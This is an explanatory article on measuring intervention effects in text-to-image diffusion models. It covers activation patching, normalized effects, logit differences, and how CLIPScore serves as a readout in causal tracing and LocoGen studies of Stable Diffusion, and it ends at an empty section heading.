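# Image-level metrics for measuring intervention effects in text-to-image generation

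## Why the effect of a patch is harder to score in an image than in text

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 produce a picture from a written description. To find out which part of such a model makes a car blue or puts a cat to the left of a dog, researchers often change the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) while the picture is forming, then look at the result. This method, called intervention, comes from work on language models. A language model outputs scores for possible next words, so researchers can measure an intervention's effect directly from those scores. A picture contains no such scores, so researchers have to choose a readout, a number computed from the output to express what the intervention did. Different readouts can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

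### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the models that these experiments examine are diffusion models. In training, such a network receives images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. If z_0 stands for the clean image and ε for the noise, the mixture at noise level t is

z_t = α_t · z_0 + σ_t · ε

where the weights α_t and σ_t shift from nearly all image to nearly all noise as t grows. Generation runs the other way. It begins from pure noise, the network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Each pass is a denoising step. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used 28 steps per picture with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, needed only four with the fast "schnell"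 version of FLUX.1.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and ran the diffusion process on that grid rather than on the pixels. A decoder then converts the latent into pixels in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent for a 512-by-512 image holds 16,384 numbers, while the image itself holds 786,432.

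A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid and expands it again, and cross-attention layers connect it to the prompt. Each image location has a query, each text vector has a key and a value, and the match between query and key determines how much of that value the location receives. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Newer models mostly replace the U-Net with a transformer. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) also reports that Stable Diffusion relied on CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts, which accepts only 77 tokens, and that its successors add the larger T5-XXL. FLUX.1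 has 19 transformer blocks that process text and image with separate weights, joined only by attention, followed by 38 blocks that process both together.

Guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the sampler runs the denoising network twice, with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

prediction = ε_empty + w · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

With w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, any change an intervention makes to the prompted pass is multiplied by 7.5 in the prediction. The effect therefore depends on which pass a researcher changes. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, specifies the prompted pass.

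The last input is the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the model produces the same picture, so any difference between two runs that share a seed comes from what the experimenter changed. With a new seed, the car may face the other way and be on a different street.

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text-to-image model offers more places to intervene than a language model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 transformer blocks, so a 28-step run has 672 combinations of block and step, not counting individual attention heads or image positions.

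### Activation patching

The most important intervention here is activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a layer, an attention head or an MLP (the feed-forward part of a transformer layer). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with an example about landmarks. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output. The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that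 component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter then repeats the patched run for each of the other components.

In an image experiment, the clean prompt might be "a blue car" and the corrupted prompt "a red car", with the same seed for all three runs. The experimenter copies the activation of, for example, one cross-attention layer, at one denoising step or at all of them, and checks whether the red car turns blue. Images add a difficulty because activations also carry the layout of the scene. Copying whole feature maps often disturbs unrelated parts of the image, according to *ActErase* (2026), so its method for removing concepts from diffusion models patches only selected positions.

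Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key words. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in the language model GPT-2 XL, the peak in the early-to-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution, into states unlike those that arise in training. Some evidence for this comes from GPT-2 small, in a task where the model must choose between two names. Certain attention heads normally place 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they placed 26% on one name and 21% on the other, whereas swapping the names kept the original pattern with the roles exchanged.

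The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this "denoising", which is unrelated to the denoising steps of a diffusion model. Copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the activation is necessary. If an output requires both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover it, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If either component suffices, restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact.

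### Raw and normalized effects

Let m be whatever readout the experimenter has chosen. The raw effect of a patch is

m(patched) − m(corrupted)

which is also the form that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses for robot-control models. The normalized effect divides this by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

[m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

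A value of 0 means the patch didn't change the readout, and 1 means it restored the readout to its clean value. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it works only if the corruption changed the readout by a fair amount. The table shows invented scores for how well images from four seeds match "a blue car".

| Seed | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Raw effect | Denominator | Normalized effect |
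|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.320 | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 10 |
| D | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.010 | −0.001 | −10 |

Seeds C and D differ by only 0.002 in the clean score but by 20 in the normalized effect. One seed like this can dominate an average. The mean over A, B and C is 3.67, although two of the three seeds gave 0.5. Dividing the sum of the raw effects by the sum of the denominators gives 0.58, which is far more sensible.

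Language-model researchers have handled the same problem in various ways. The code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sets the denominator to 1 when it is exactly zero and otherwise takes its absolute value. That would correct the sign for seed D but leave the size at 10. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. Discarding is safer, but the result then holds only for prompts on which the corruption had a clear effect.

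Normalized scores for the match between image and text sometimes fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) patched the image encoders of models that take images as input rather than generate them, and normalized image-text similarity by the formula above. For the highest-ranked image tokens, a single run of SmolVLM on blurred images gave a value of −0.49. For Qwen-2.5, under a different corruption, the mean was 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.38 across runs. They attribute values outside the range to patches that overshoot the difference between clean and corrupted. The formula alone cannot distinguish a real overshoot from a small denominator, so it helps to see the raw effects too.

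### The logit difference

A language model ends its computation with one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To obtain probabilities it exponentiates the logits and divides each by the sum of them all. In the ratio of two probabilities that sum cancels:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit of Mary − logit of John)

The exponent is the logit difference, and it fixes the odds between two answers whatever the rest of the vocabulary is doing.

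The standard text example is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference in favor of the correct name was 3.56, and the correct name scored above the other one 99.3% of the time. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) rounds the mean difference to 3.5, which gives odds of about 33 to 1 (e^3.5 ≈ 33). The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. In a sentence with exactly these values, "Mary" would have a probability of 49%, "John" about 1.5%, and all other continuations together the remaining half.

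Suppose a corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, so that the difference becomes −3.5. A patch that brings it to 0 has a raw effect of 3.5 and a normalized effect of 3.5/7, or 0.5. Because the denominator is large, random variation in the third decimal place has a negligible effect on the score.

Many experiments have used probability as the readout, which might seem more natural than logit difference. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five adjacent layers, one token at a time, and summed the effects over layers. Then they divided the total at the last token of the subject by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping subjects, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so probability showed a larger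 effect at the last token while logit difference showed a larger effect at the middle tokens. The choice of readout therefore affects how strongly these patches support an earlier hypothesis that models process facts at the last subject token.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect it can measure. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by patching, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. One of the two heads scored −0.022, short of the threshold of −0.027, so they missed it when using probability. They detected both heads using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

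### Four useful properties

The logit difference is useful mainly because of four properties. First, it is computed directly from the model's output, so scoring a patch doesn't require a person to interpret the sentence or a second network that could add its own errors.

The logit difference also contrasts two answers. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, so the subtraction cancels its contribution. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly. A patch that breaks the model and leaves both names equally likely therefore raises the logit difference from −3.5 to 0, which gives a normalized effect of 0.5 even though the patch restores nothing. They advise checking each answer separately. *Temporal Preference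 Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting log-probabilities for both answers alongside the normalized logit difference.

In a language model, patches have roughly additive effects on the logits. The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, and the logits are nearly a linear function of that sum, so a component that adds 1 to a logit adds about 1 whatever the other components have done. The effect on a probability depends much more on its starting value. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Additivity in the logits is still only approximate, since some attention heads compensate when others fail, which hides part of the damage.

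The logit difference is also continuous, so it can register effects too small to change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues patched a single direction in one MLP layer and reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but the model's answer changed in only 4.2% of cases. However, a change in a continuous metric does not show that the patch acts through the mechanism the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues chose this patch to demonstrate an illusion, and they argue that it works by activating a normally dormant pathway.

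### What an image offers instead

An image model outputs a grid of pixel values, none of which is a score for "blue" or "red". The denoising network doesn't output such a score either, since it estimates noise at each step. An experimenter can compute the distance between the corrupted and patched images, but a large distance could equally mean a blue car, a red truck or a ruined image. A person or a program has to examine the patched image to determine which it is.

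That observer is often another neural network. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) uses CLIP and LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, but uses a separate measure for artistic style because it finds both less reliable there. Mazur and colleagues relied on people for ten of their experiments. Annotators saw pairs of pictures with the same seed, without knowing which one came from the intervention, and answered one question by choosing from a fixed set of labels. Where three people labeled the same pairs, their agreement was good but imperfect, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.71 and 0.80, whereas reading a logit involves no comparable disagreement.

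A score from an outside model must also measure the change the intervention was meant to make. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures, and logged the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", the unmodified picture scored 0.3205. The intervention worked best in the final part of the U-Net, but the score there fell to 0.2464. Because the prompt didn't mention spectacles, the score didn't measure whether they had been added, and anyone relying on it alone would have judged the most successful version to be the worst.

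The contrast between two answers is the easiest property of text metrics to reproduce for images. A paired difference subtracts the readout for the old value of an attribute from the readout for the new one, such as the match with "a blue car" minus the match with "a red car". Anything that raises both matches equally, such as a larger or sharper car, cancels out. The paired difference also has the same weakness as in text. A patch that reduces the picture to gray mush destroys the match with "a red car" along with everything else, so the difference rises towards zero and looks like a partial success. The observer is also judging a picture unlike those used to validate it.

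Additivity is harder to recover in an image than in text. The effect of a patch at step 6 of 28 passes through 22 more runs of the denoising network, the decoder, and whatever model is used to score the picture, and nothing in that chain makes the effects of two patches add up. Whether the score changes continuously with the size of the effect also depends on who or what judges the image. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses visual inspection for some of its tests. Removing one of 4,096 image patches from a block's output left no visible change, while removing all of them took away the attribute, such as the curl of a person's hair. Visual inspection therefore can't distinguish a small contribution from none.

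Measuring a patch's effect also takes more runs in an image model. A language model gives the probability of every possible next token in one pass, whereas an image model produces only one picture per run. To estimate how often a patched model generates a blue car, an experimenter must run it with many seeds. If 12 of 20 cars come out blue, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

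Some researchers avoid scoring the image for part of their work. The circuit graphs of Mazur and colleagues explain the activation of one internal feature at one position and one denoising step. That activation is a single number, like a logit, but they still had to judge their interventions on finished images. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions directly from the activations, which gives a likelihood for each answer. More commonly, researchers use an external measure, very often CLIP's similarity between an image and a text, which is the basis of CLIPScore.

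## CLIPScore as the readout: causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text. It is fast to compute and accepts any text, so a researcher can use the same code to check for a blue car, a running deer or the style of Monet. This made it a convenient readout for the first large patching experiments on Stable Diffusion, but how informative the score is depends on how CLIP was trained.

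### How CLIP learns to match images with texts

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduces CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

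Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, any image could go with any text, which gives more than a billion possible pairings, and only 32,768 of them are real. For image i, CLIP gives text j the probability

P(text j | image i) = exp(s · cos(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(s · cos(i, k))

where k runs over all the texts in the batch and s is a scale that the model learns, up to a limit of 100. Training raises the probability of the real text for each image and, in the other direction, of the real image for each text. CLIP doesn't have to predict the words of a caption, only to pick the right caption out of the batch.

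This formula has the same form as a language model's probabilities, with s · cos in place of the logit. When someone compares two texts for the same image, the sum cancels as before:

P(new text) / P(old text) = exp(s · [cos(image, new) − cos(image, old)])

A paired difference of cosines, multiplied by s, is therefore a logit difference, though it comes from CLIP, not the model that generated the image. With s at 100, a paired difference of 0.01 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and one of 0.05 gives odds of 148 to 1, so small differences can matter. A single cosine can't be interpreted this way, because adding 0.1 to every cosine in the batch would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore does not determine what a value of 0.28 means on its own.

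### From the cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a score for image captions:

CLIPScore(image, text) = 2.5 · max(cos(image, text), 0)

CLIPScore uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and divides it into a 7-by-7 grid. It puts "A photo depicts" before each caption because this slightly improved agreement with human judgments. Observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the score can in theory reach 2.5.

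The factor suits only that version of CLIP, and some papers leave it out. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), for example, multiplies the plain cosine from a larger CLIP model by 100. A cosine of 0.30 can appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30, and a different CLIP model may give a different cosine for the same picture and text. Researchers can't reuse a threshold from another paper unless they compute the score the same way.

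Hessel and colleagues designed the score to work without human-written reference captions, and it did well on plain descriptions of photographs. Its rank correlation with one set of 17,000 expert ratings was 0.512, compared with 0.501 for the best earlier metric. In another test, each photograph had a correct caption and a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, so even a paired difference had the wrong sign for about one photograph in eight. The score did much worse on captions for news photographs, which usually name a person or place. It agreed with people's choice between two captions only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

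Several of these tests compared two captions for the same picture, whereas a patching experiment keeps the caption fixed and compares two pictures. A patch may also distort a picture in ways not found in photographs. CLIPScore's agreement with human judgments may therefore not extend to patching experiments.

A change in the score may also come from something other than the object in the text. Kumar S and colleagues patched CLIP's own image encoder for 100 pictures with descriptions such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Each image token's effect on the similarity had a correlation of only 0.062 with the overlap between that token's patch and the object described. A higher CLIPScore is therefore weak evidence about which part of the picture improved. The result doesn't prove that CLIP relies on the background, because attention moves information between tokens, and a token that starts as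 background can end up carrying information about the lady.

### Restoring one layer at a time

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with noise, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a caption such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", which removed the style from the image. They then restored one layer's clean activations at every denoising step. If Van Gogh's style returned, they called that layer a causal state for style.

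They repeated this for each of 70 layers in the U-Net: 26 in the part that shrinks the latent grid, 5 in the middle and 39 in the part that expands it again. The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, and there they restored one layer at one token position. Their captions came from simple templates:

| Attribute | Example | How they built the set | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
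| Objects | "a photo of a vase in a room" | 24 objects × 7 locations | 168 |
| Style | "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" | 80 objects × 7 artists | 560 |
| Color | "a blue car" | 80 objects × 7 colors | 560 |
| Action | "a giraffe eating" | 14 animals × 4 actions | 56 |

Even with one image per caption and U-Net layer, this design produces 94,080 patched images. People could not feasibly judge that many one by one, so the experiment needed an automatic readout.

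### What the absolute value and the missing baseline can hide

Basu and colleagues defined the indirect effect of restoring a layer as

|CLIPScore(restored picture, caption) − CLIPScore(corrupted picture, caption)|

They then dropped the corrupted term, because it is the same for every layer, and used CLIPScore(restored picture, caption) alone. The table shows what can go wrong, using scores and a threshold (0.26) that are both invented.

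| Case | Caption | What the patch does | Corrupted | Restored | Signed effect | Absolute effect | Passes 0.26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a blue car" | Turns a red car blue | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| B | "a blue car" | Ruins the picture | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| C | "a yellow banana" | Makes the yellow slightly stronger | 0.27 | 0.28 | +0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| D | "a yellow banana" | Nothing | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

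The absolute value gives A and B the same effect, although one patch works and the other destroys the car. In the ICLR 2024 version, Basu and colleagues define the effect without the absolute value, which solves this problem. It also makes their shortcut of ranking layers by the restored score consistent, because this gives the same order as the signed effect but not the absolute effect.

Researchers can safely drop the corrupted score when ranking layers on one fixed set of captions. Dropping it causes problems when they compare different captions or apply a fixed threshold. Bananas are usually yellow, so noise on the word "yellow" may leave the banana unchanged. The patch in case D has no effect, yet the image passes the threshold, while case A fails despite having the largest improvement in the table. Without the clean score, researchers also can't calculate a normalized effect, so a restored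 score of 0.25 could be a full recovery or a small part of one.

### A threshold from ten prompts

Basu and colleagues explain in the conference version that they needed a threshold because pictures that matched the caption scored only slightly higher than pictures that didn't. To set it, they asked people to judge, yes or no, whether patched pictures for ten prompts per attribute were faithful to the original captions. For each attribute, they kept the layers that passed on all ten prompts, averaged each layer's CLIPScore over those prompts, and applied the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions.

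Checking the score against human judgment separately for each attribute was sensible, and it partly makes up for the missing baseline, as long as the ten prompts have corrupted scores similar to those of the full set. But the rule doesn't use the scores of layers that people rejected. Suppose that three accepted layers average 0.29, 0.28 and 0.26, while a rejected layer averages 0.27. The threshold is then 0.26, and the rejected layer counts as causal in the main experiment. Such mistakes are likely when good and bad pictures have scores this similar. Comparing the scores of accepted and rejected layers would show how common they are.

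Basu and colleagues also wrote 96 captions for viewpoint and 96 for count, but they left both attributes out of the main analysis because the unmodified model often got them wrong. If the clean run for "six laptops" produces four laptops, a patch has no correct behavior to restore. CLIPScore would also have been a poor readout for count because CLIP is unreliable at counting.

### The layers that passed

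The U-Net layers that passed were scattered across the network, most densely in the upsampling part, and they differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, color or action. In the second downsampling block, restoring a convolutional layer brought back objects, and restoring a feed-forward layer brought back color. Restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back action, but cross-attention layers mattered little overall. Basu and colleagues found this surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net through those layers.

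The text encoder gave a much simpler result. Only one state passed for all four attributes, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the corrupted words. In the sample pictures, restoring that state brings back the sandwich or the running deer, while restoring a later layer usually doesn't.

However, CLIPScore is closely related to the model under study. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) found that, of Stable Diffusion's activations, those in the final layers of this encoder best predicted people's ratings of object attributes. This suggests that the diffusion process mostly turns CLIP's representation of the prompt into pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, according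 to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). If CLIP barely distinguishes two phrases, Stable Diffusion may produce the wrong picture and CLIPScore may miss the error for the same reason. A detector trained separately on labeled photographs would be less likely to share that weakness.

### Changing a fact by editing weights

Basu and colleagues also tested the text-encoder result by changing the model's weights. Their method, DiffQuickFix, rewrites one matrix W, which produces the output of the first self-attention layer. The user chooses an old phrase and a new one, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". Let k_i be the vector that enters the matrix for the old phrase, and v_i the output of the original matrix for the new phrase. The method then minimizes

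Σ_i ‖W k_i − v_i‖² + λ ‖W − W_original‖²

The first term makes the old phrase produce the new phrase's output, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. Because the problem has an exact solution, an edit takes about a second, compared with about six minutes for methods that retrain the U-Net. After the same edit to any of the other eleven self-attention layers, the images still closely matched the old concept. This supports the location that causal tracing identified without relying on the threshold, though it still relies on CLIPScore.

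For outdated facts, the pictures were scored against two captions. One might name Donald Trump as the president of the United States, and the other might name Joe Biden, who held the office at the time.

| | Old fact | New fact | Paired difference (new − old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| After the edit | 0.23 | 0.29 | +0.06 |

The paired difference rose by 0.12 and changed sign. Damage to the picture could explain the 0.05 fall in the match with the old fact, but not the 0.07 rise in the match with the new one. The size of these numbers suggests that they are plain cosines. If so, and if s is 100, CLIP's odds went from about 400 to 1 in favor of the old fact to about 400 to 1 in favor of the new one.

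This is stronger evidence than any single CLIPScore in the paper, but it comes from a weight edit, which changes every later image the model makes, rather than a patch. It shows that changing this layer is enough to change the image, but it doesn't show that the layer stores the fact, and some of the failures suggest that it doesn't. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, removing Van Gogh's style did not fully work for the prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't mention the painter. The edit seems to change what a name refers to while leaving the U-Net able to produce the original image from other phrases.

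Basu and colleagues tested style removal with a single metric, CLIPScore. When they removed 50 artists at once, the CLIPScore between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. A general loss of image quality could also cause this drop. To check their single-concept edits, they measured CLIPScore for other concepts, such as Monet after removing Van Gogh, and found almost no change.

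### LocoGen: two prompts in one run

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the causal tracing on newer models and then tried a different intervention, LocoGen, which uses two prompts in the same run. Most of the cross-attention layers receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but a few adjacent layers receive "a painting". If the house loses Van Gogh's style, those few layers control that style.

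A model with M cross-attention layers has M − m + 1 windows of m adjacent layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so it has 15 two-layer windows. For each window, the experimenters generated images for a set of prompts and averaged their CLIPScores. For styles and objects, they scored the images against the original prompt and chose the window with the lowest average, because they wanted to remove the style or object. For facts, they scored the images against the updated answer, such as "Joe Biden", and chose the window with the highest average. They looked for the smallest window whose average score met a threshold. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score for style leveled off after two layers.

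The table gives the first layer of the chosen window in each model.

| Model | Window size | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 3 or 5 | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 3 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Depends on the prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president |

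OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images generated by Midjourney, and its windows match those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the fine-tuning data. SD-XL is larger, with 70 cross-attention layers, so even a five-layer window is a small part of it. The paper is inconsistent about the window sizes for SD-XL, so the starting layers are more informative than the exact widths.

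These results are compatible with the earlier finding that cross-attention layers matter little, because the two experiments tested different things. Basu, Zhao and colleagues restored one cross-attention layer while all the others still received a noisy prompt, and found that one clean layer is rarely sufficient to bring an attribute back. LocoGen changes the prompt for a few layers and leaves the rest intact, so its removal experiments test whether those few are necessary.

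Choosing the window with the lowest CLIPScore carries the same risk as in case B, because a window that ruins the picture also scores low. In the experiments with single neurons, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues switched off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the chosen layers and took a lower CLIPScore as evidence that the style had gone. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, and both changes could lower the score. The search for facts is safer, because a ruined picture is unlikely to resemble Joe Biden. LocoGen's algorithm scores every picture against both the original prompt and the new one, but uses only one of the scores. Subtracting one from the other would have given a paired difference without any further scoring.

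The paper also includes a human check. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, one from the normal model and one from the LocoGen run, and rated from 1 to 5 how far the attribute had changed. The headline result is that 92.58% of ratings were above 1, where 1 means no change at all. A stricter standard gives a less uniform picture:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
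|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28% | 63.61% | 37.50% |
| Objects | 92.22% | 81.11% | 62.22% |
| Facts | 100.00% | 95.83% | 86.67% |

Across all attributes, 74% of ratings were 3 or more. Facts did best, and they were also the only attribute for which the experimenters looked for the match to rise instead of fall. This difference in readout may not explain the result, because facts may be easier to change or easier for people to judge. The study also didn't compare the chosen windows with others, so it confirms that the chosen layers have an effect but not that selecting them by CLIPScore found the best ones.

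### Do SD-XL and DeepFloyd lack causal states?

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues applied the original tracing method to newer models and often found little. SD-XL had no unique causal state in its text encoders, although about 5% of its U-Net layers still passed the test. DeepFloyd had no strong causal state in either its text encoder or its U-Net. They concluded that a unique causal state arises only when a model uses CLIP as its only text encoder.

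This is probably partly due to the models themselves. SD-XL combines two text encoders, so restoring one state in one of them may leave the corrupted information in the other. DeepFloyd uses a T5 encoder, in which each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Information about "Van Gogh" can therefore spread to several positions, and restoring one of them may not be enough. The sample pictures are evidence for this that doesn't depend on CLIPScore. For "a dog in a forest", none of the restored DeepFloyd layers shown brings the picture back.

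Still, "no causal state" means only that no single restored state raised the score enough. This could also happen if five layers each contributed a fifth of the effect. Averaging over prompts could hide an effect too. LocoGen found that the controlling layers in DeepFloyd depend on the prompt, so a layer that matters for Monet but not for Van Gogh would get only a middling average. CLIPScore adds to the uncertainty because faithful and unfaithful pictures scored so similarly in the original experiment. A threshold that works for one model may also be too strict for another, and a figure such as 5% of layers depends directly on the threshold.

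CLIPScore did show clear effects in SD-XL when the experimenters changed the prompt for several adjacent layers. The metric can therefore detect interventions in that model, and the more likely cause of the weak result is that layers were restored one at a time. Researchers could test this by restoring pairs of states and scoring the patched images again with a detector, human raters or a paired difference. For now, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that restoring a single state is rarely sufficient in these models.

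### What later studies kept and replaced

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* moved the search from U-Nets to the blocks of several transformer models and introduced a new dataset for it. It still used CLIP as a readout, but alongside other measures. LocoGen's approach of sending a different prompt to selected layers has stayed in use longer than adding noise. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) describes this "prompt injection" as the most common strategy for locating knowledge in text-to-image models.

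They replaced it in their own work because they wanted to study choices that the prompt leaves open, such as whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman. They generated pictures from such prompts, labeled each picture with an external classifier, and trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the label. Self-attention layers generally gave better predictions than cross-attention layers, although cross-attention usually gets more emphasis. Good predictions don't prove that a layer causes the choice, so they also pushed the activations of a few self-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards the less common outcome.

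To score that intervention, they used a face classifier to measure how far the mix of men and women was from the target mix. This distance fell from 0.564 to 0.087. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, hardly changed, going from 0.6155 to 0.6140. They wanted this result, because it meant that the pictures still fitted the prompt. But the CLIP score would have been useless for measuring the intervention's effect, since a man and a woman match "a photo of a person" equally well.

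## What CLIPScore misses: word order, attribute binding and counts

CLIPScore can fail even when the caption specifies exactly what should be in the picture. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" describe different pictures, but they contain the same words, and CLIP often gives them nearly the same score. Researchers call this bag-of-words behavior, because the score depends on which concepts are present and hardly at all on how they fit together. The score therefore misses binding, the link between an attribute and its object. The evidence comes from tests of CLIP on ordinary pictures, without patching.

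### Why training rarely rewards word order

CLIP's training only requires it to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch. If the image shows a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are usually enough, because the other captions describe unrelated scenes such as kitchens, beaches and football matches. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "the grass is eating the horse", which is rare in captions from the internet.

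*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by shuffling all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard set of photographs. CLIP then had to find the photograph for each caption among 5,000. It ranked the right one first for 30.1% of the normal captions and 20.5% of the shuffled ones, compared with 0.02% for guessing. Shuffling reduced the number of correct answers by about a third, so word order contributes something, but the words alone were enough for most of the correct answers.

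### Swapped captions and paired pictures

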